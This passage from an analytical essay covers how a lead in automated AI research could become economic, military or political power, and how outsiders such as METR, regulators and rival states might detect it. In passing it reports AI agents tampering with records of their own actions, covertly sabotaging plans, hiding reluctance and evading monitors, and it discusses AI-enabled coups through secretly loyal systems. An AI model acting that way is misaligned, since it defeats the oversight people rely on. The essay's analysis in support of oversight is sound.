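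Wealth does not automatically give a state control over others. The American economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Sytsma leaves open whether an economic lead would bring political or military dominance, which would depend on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices. A much richer state would probably need to overcome nuclear deterrence, or persuade its rivals that it could, before it could control them.

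### Political power

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or leak a plan. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check on power, because a small group could use AI systems in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need.

They identify three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly make AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could build in a secret loyalty that tests fail to find, and AI systems that design their successors could pass it on. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Sole possession of automated research would make exclusive access more likely, since a few executives or officials could direct millions of AI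 systems while nobody outside the project had anything comparable.

A group trying to seize power in its own country needs an advantage over that country's institutions more than over foreign rivals. A company could be level with a foreign competitor and still have much better AI than its own country's parliament, courts and newspapers. Using a model internally before releasing it therefore gives a company a lead over those institutions. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for more than three months before the public could use a similar model.

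How quickly the group could act depends on what the state has already automated. If the army and civil service ran on AI systems secretly loyal to the group, a coup could take days. If people still did most of the work, the group would have to persuade or replace them, and its preparations would be easier to notice. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with privileged access to advanced AI could start by using it to persuade key decision-makers, while automating state functions would reduce the need for human support over a longer period. One safeguard is to provide other branches of government and civil society with AI good enough to detect and contest abuses.

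| Route to power | What takes the time | Time lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking rivals' AI programmes | Finding flaws before defenders do | Weeks to months |
| Better planning with existing forces | Getting commanders to use and trust the AI | Months |
| Coup in a highly automated state | Gaining control of systems already in use | Days to months |
| Coup in a state that people still run | Replacing or winning over officials and soldiers | Probably years |
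| New weapons in large numbers | Tests, factories and training | Years |
| 100-fold income gap | Construction and adoption across the economy | About 10 years on average with a self-reinforcing technology lead, longer without one |

The economic figure comes from Sytsma's simulations, and the others are rough judgements. With a lead of a few months, the leader would have to rely on software or on machines that others had already put in place. It could gain the slower forms of power if it first used a fast one, such as sabotage, to hold its rivals back for years.

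### The leader's own government

A company is also subject to its state, which can regulate it, seize its computers or arrest its managers. Suppose a company's AI discovers how to break a widely used form of encryption. Pruet and colleagues list such breakthroughs among the advances that could make crises between states more dangerous, so the government would want a say in what happened next.

If the company reported the discovery, officials could ask it to pause the research or limit who saw the results. The company would have good reason to cooperate, because the same officials could hurt its business in other ways. But officials would first have to know about the discovery, and a company intent on gaining power would have strong reason not to tell them.

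A state could respond with orders instead of requests, and it has far more force than any company. Its main difficulty would be time. If software improved 500-fold in about two months, as in the earlier example with an eightfold jump, officials would have only a few weeks to understand what had happened, agree on a response and find people able to run the systems.

A government takeover of the company would also leave power concentrated. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with badly designed powers over AI research could slow down every company except one it favours. A president or prime minister with exclusive access to the best AI would be in the position that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, and the state could use its lead against other states.

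### Rivals who act first

Other states may act before the lead becomes decisive. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang based a deterrence proposal on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs.

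When a state bids for such power, its rivals can expect that it will either succeed and be able to dominate everyone else, or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. They therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, through means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If every state knows that its rivals would do this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

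A nuclear power can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds, so it has to know how far the project has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard this is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points to a related assumption, that there is some level of AI progress that states can monitor and at which they can still intervene in time to prevent superintelligence.

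A software-driven intelligence explosion would make both conditions harder to meet, since it could happen within a few months on chips the leader already had. The leader's cyber defences might also improve during that time. If a rival waited for proof, covert sabotage could stop working, leaving missiles as its only option.

Pruet and colleagues explain when the weaker side has reason to attack. If AI's benefits grow gradually with investment, the weaker side loses more by starting a war than by staying behind. If a small lead can suddenly become decisive, waiting may be worse than attacking. Suppose a state thinks domination would be ten times as bad as the war its strike would cause. A strike that was certain to work would be worth making once the chance of domination exceeded one in ten, so the state might attack a project that would probably never have threatened it.

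Such decisions would also have to be quick. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* responds to critics that building superintelligence creates this tension whether or not states adopt MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would reduce the danger.

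Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend making the AI industry and the systems it depends on more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. They think a race driven by belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage is a serious risk to the United States. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. RAND suggests that firms or nations that lose the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they are more resilient to the accidents and disruption the technology causes.

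### How fast people put AI to use

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a sudden lead in AI would bring comparable power. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process in which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or managers demand evidence before they trust it.

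If they are right, a leader could be years ahead of its rivals in AI and still have an ordinary army and economy. Rivals would also have less reason to attack. Pruet and colleagues use "normal technology" as their example of AI whose benefits arrive gradually, the case in which a weaker state does better by waiting.

This is a strong objection to fast economic dominance, and Danzig's view of military adoption supports it. It is much weaker against dominance through cyber operations, because a leader can use its own hacking systems without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. AI companies have also adopted AI quickly in their own research. Anthropic's automated share, for example, rose from 1% to 26% in five months. States also adopt weapons faster when losing a war. Pruet and colleagues note that drones and digital operations in Ukraine have undermined old assumptions about whether large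 weapons can survive.

### Whether the leader can command its systems

All of these routes require AI systems to do what the leader wants. Today's systems sometimes disobey instructions and misrepresent their work, and Chan and colleagues report that recent generations have become harder to oversee. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

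Automating research could make the problem worse. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the work, they could lose the expertise and opportunities they need to find and fix faults. A system with aims of its own could also corrupt the development of its successors. The leader would then rely on systems that its staff understood less and less.

If a leader told its AI systems to plan a coup or disable another country's defences, they might openly refuse, or they could secretly hand over a deliberately flawed plan. This would give some protection against abuse, but not reliable protection, because the leader could try to train the reluctance away. If a system had hidden its reluctance, though, the leader would have trouble telling whether the training had worked. The leader could test its systems on simulated targets, but might not learn how good their plan was until the attack had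 begun.

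## Could outsiders tell that a developer had crossed the line?

Rivals and governments can respond to sole possession of automated research only if they know about it. A developer could reach that point without releasing a product or telling anyone, because it uses new systems for its own research first. Chan and colleagues therefore expect much of the relevant data to exist only inside the companies. Outsiders would also need data from several companies at once, because proof that one company had automated its research would not show whether its rivals had done the same.

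### What a company could measure

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics covering AI's ability, its share of the work, the speed of progress, human oversight, and spending on people and compute.

Ability is the easiest of these to test. Companies already publish scores on benchmarks of research tasks, though most of these tasks are software engineering and few involve choosing what to research. A more informative experiment would give the same tasks to AI alone, to people alone and to people working with AI. If people with AI still did better than AI alone, removing the staff would slow the work, so the research would not be fully automated. This experiment tests the definition more directly than any other metric, but it requires expensive experts, and the result depends on how skilled they are and which tasks they get.

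A company can measure AI's share of the work by surveying its staff or installing software that records how they spend their time. A shift from writing code to instructing AI and checking its output would be strong evidence of automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest asking how far AI influenced each major decision, such as whether to launch a training run, and listing what AI systems may do without human approval. These two metrics would be especially useful near full automation, since setting high-level direction is among the last things people still do. But they could mislead, because researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations, and a required approval may be a formality.

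The main measure of how fast AI research is progressing is how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach a given score. Even a large drop in the compute needed would not show that AI had caused it.

Several metrics measure how well a company oversees its AI systems. The company can tell a system to sabotage an experiment and see whether its monitors notice, count real sabotage attempts, or count the faults people find in AI's work. These metrics reveal little about how much research AI does, but they bear on whether a leader could control its own systems. A count of zero sabotage attempts could mean that there were none or that the AI systems hid them. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR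 has not verified this.

Spending is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a rise in compute's share could mean either that AI is doing more of the research or that the company is training larger models. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research staff and $8 billion on research compute, so compute is 80% of the total. If it doubles its compute budget to train larger models, the share rises to 89% even if AI does no more of the research than before. Knowing how much compute goes to running AI researchers and how much to training would help distinguish the two explanations.

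| Indicator | Who can see it | Possible cause of a false alarm | Possible cause of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Anyone, for released models | Test answers were in the training data | Scores are already near the maximum |
| Staff surveys | The company, which may publish a summary | Staff are enthusiastic about new tools | Staff no longer count tasks they have handed over |
| Compute needed for a given score | Outsiders, roughly, for released models | The gain came from training at a larger scale | The best possible score rises while lower scores get no cheaper |
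| Compute used to run AI internally | The company, and perhaps its cloud provider | Demand from customers falls | AI researchers become cheaper to run |
| Compute's share of research spending | The company | Training runs get larger | Chips get cheaper |
| Number of researchers | Outsiders, roughly, from sites such as LinkedIn | The company cuts costs or changes strategy | People stay because AI makes them more productive |

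Companies already use benchmarks, tests for misaligned behaviour and staff surveys, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on how much work their agents do. Automatic time-tracking, surveys of major decisions and systematic records of faults in AI's work are mostly still proposals. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies would collect most of this data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company seeking investors could instead have an incentive to overstate it.

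Many of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened, and they might barely change at the most important moment. If AI did everything except set the direction of research, the figures would show almost complete automation even though people still limited the pace. When AI took over that task too, the automated share might rise by only one percentage point. In the earlier example, where AI is 900 times as fast as people, that last point makes research labour ten times as productive.

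### Signs visible from outside

A company with an automated laboratory would want chips for its AI researchers and might take them from customers. Outsiders could then notice higher prices, tighter usage limits or slower service. But a growing company could avoid these signs. If a company that used about half of its compute for R&D, as OpenAI did in 2025, doubled its compute and gave all the new chips to research, it would triple its research compute without taking any chips from customers. Public estimates based on spending would show the growth, but not how many chips ran AI researchers and how many trained models.

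A cloud company that rents out the chips could know more than other outsiders, because it sees how many chips a customer uses and may be able to infer what they are being used for. Google, which rents chips to Anthropic, would therefore be unusually well placed to observe it, but Google is also a rival with its own reasons to keep quiet about what it learns.

Hiring is a poor early sign because people become more valuable as AI does more of the work around them, so a company may keep hiring until it is very close to full automation. A sudden halt in hiring while research output kept rising would be more suspicious, but by then the company might already have crossed the line.

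A company that stopped publishing research would attract little attention, since the leading American laboratories rarely publish their advances now. The pace of releases would also be hard to interpret. Faster research could bring more frequent releases, but so could stronger competition, and the only company with fully automated research might release less to keep its best systems to itself.

The sign outsiders would find hardest to ignore is a rapid series of results that would normally take years, especially in several unrelated areas at once. Even this could come from a single new technique, such as the one that improved reasoning in OpenAI's o1. The leader also chooses which results to announce, so outsiders may underestimate its progress. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's latest internal models to the data raised the estimate of the company's speed-up from about 1.7 times to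 1.9.

Delays in release would matter more as progress accelerated. Near the end of the 17-month curve in the worked example, a 105-day delay, like the one for Mythos Preview, would leave the public with software nearly 20 times worse than the company's internal software.

No developer has fully automated its research, so nobody has been able to test whether any of these signs would reveal it.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

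METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the best available test of what outsiders can learn with a company's cooperation. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR, a non-profit funded by donations, took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

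The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic gave them measurements from each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up research, and forecasts for a future model. It also told them when each model became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers these dates among the most useful facts in the assessment because they put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as publicly known ones.

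METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but even with this much access, it could not rule out a much smaller or larger speedup.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment without METR's agreement. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers can see METR's overall conclusions but have to trust its judgement about much of the evidence.

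Its independence was limited in other ways. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety research, but Anthropic withdrew from that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

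Access nevertheless revealed that Anthropic privately thought it might have crossed its threshold, a twofold speed-up from AI. Its public risk report in August had put the speed-up below two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was only slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more.

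METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But the public did not learn until November, nearly four months later, that those models might already have passed the early warning threshold.

METR had already found problems with Anthropic's reporting in May, when it judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not examine, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

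### Evidence that would help rivals

Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because if a company disclosed which part of training had improved most, its rivals would know where to concentrate their own experiments. Proving that it was ahead would therefore help them catch up. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have helped other developers.

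On November 27 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full assessment. A week later White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that a reason for not publishing the material doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that will keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by December 11. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena the company.

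Confidential disclosure is probably the best way to reduce this conflict, though every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest that governments could publish industry-wide averages. These would protect individual companies, but they would hide sole possession. If one of five companies made progress five times as fast as before and the other four had not accelerated, the average speedup would be 1.8 times, the same as if all five had accelerated by 80%. A government would need each company's figures to know that one was pulling away.

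### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties and very costly damage, so a company whose research had sped up fivefold would not have to report the acceleration itself if it judged such harm unlikely.

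New York's similar RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU AI Act applies its rules on general-purpose models mainly to models that a company places on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model used only for internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether an unreleased AI researcher that builds a company's next product is "essential" to that product. For the models it covers, the Act requires developers to disclose some information about training compute, which many leading developers had stopped publishing by 2024. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, but their main report to regulators is due only when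 they put the model on the market.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper found that unclear definitions in American and European rules could leave internal systems uncovered. Where the rules did apply, a company might assess a system only once even though it kept changing, and regulators often lacked the information to know what to ask about. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that current reporting laws either cover internal research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report. A developer could therefore comply with all of these laws without telling any government how much of its research is done by AI.

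### Reports, resident auditors and limits on pace

Chan and colleagues propose that governments require standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and how the company oversees its systems. Companies would also have to break down their research spending, which would allow better estimates of r. The strictest rules would apply to developers at the frontier of AI research ability, or above a set level of it.

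Regular reports would work reasonably well at first. On the 17-month curve, software improves about 1.6-fold in the first three months after full automation. In the last three months it improves about 15-fold, or almost four doublings, so a quarterly report could be badly out of date before the next one arrived. With an initial eightfold jump, all nine doublings could happen between two reports.

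Companies could instead report each time their software doubled in efficiency. The time between reports would shrink from four and a half months to about two weeks as progress accelerated. Someone would still have to check the reports, which took METR eleven weeks at Anthropic. Software improves more than tenfold over the last eleven weeks of the curve.

Auditors already working inside the company could react sooner. Chan and colleagues suggest embedding independent auditors or supervisors in some AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants. Embedded auditors would not have to negotiate access each time, and they could compare what managers reported with what agents were doing that day. But the company might mislead them, or they might become too friendly with the people they supervised. They would also need their own AI tools to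 keep up with millions of automated researchers.

A government could also decide in advance what must happen if certain evidence appears. Such a rule might require a developer to stop expanding its automated workforce if monitoring failed a test or if progress exceeded a set speed. Chan and colleagues list limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period as one option governments should consider. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to slow down. According to White's letter, he has since proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

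Suppose, in the worked example, that the law allowed software to improve no more than fourfold in any three months. The limit would first affect the developer in about month 15, when its software was already more than 40 times as good as at the start. The rest of the nine doublings would then take about five months instead of two and a half. That would give officials more time and followers a chance to catch up, if the followers were still below the limit. A lower limit would take effect sooner but would delay the benefits more.

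Enforcement would depend on measuring progress in a way the developer could not easily manipulate, which nobody yet knows how to do well. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely depending on how METR analysed the same data. Officials could also abuse their enforcement powers to help a favoured company.

### A secret state project

A government that automated AI research in secret would have no reason to publish reports or admit foreign auditors, so other states would have to look for its chips, electricity use and staff. A million H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, use more than a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor generates. Satellites could probably find a new site of that size. Discovering what the chips were doing would be much harder, because a data centre full of automated researchers looks much like one that serves a chatbot. The government could also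 take over part of an existing commercial data centre.

States that agreed to limit AI research could allow closer checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor what chips do, and whistleblower programmes. Many of these technologies do not yet exist or have not been thoroughly tested. Inspectors would also need to know where all the important chips were, since a state could show them its declared data centres and run prohibited research on smuggled chips elsewhere.

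Without an agreement, other states would have to rely on spies, intercepted communications and insiders who chose to talk. A large human research programme has thousands of employees who might reveal it, but an automated one might need only a few dozen people.
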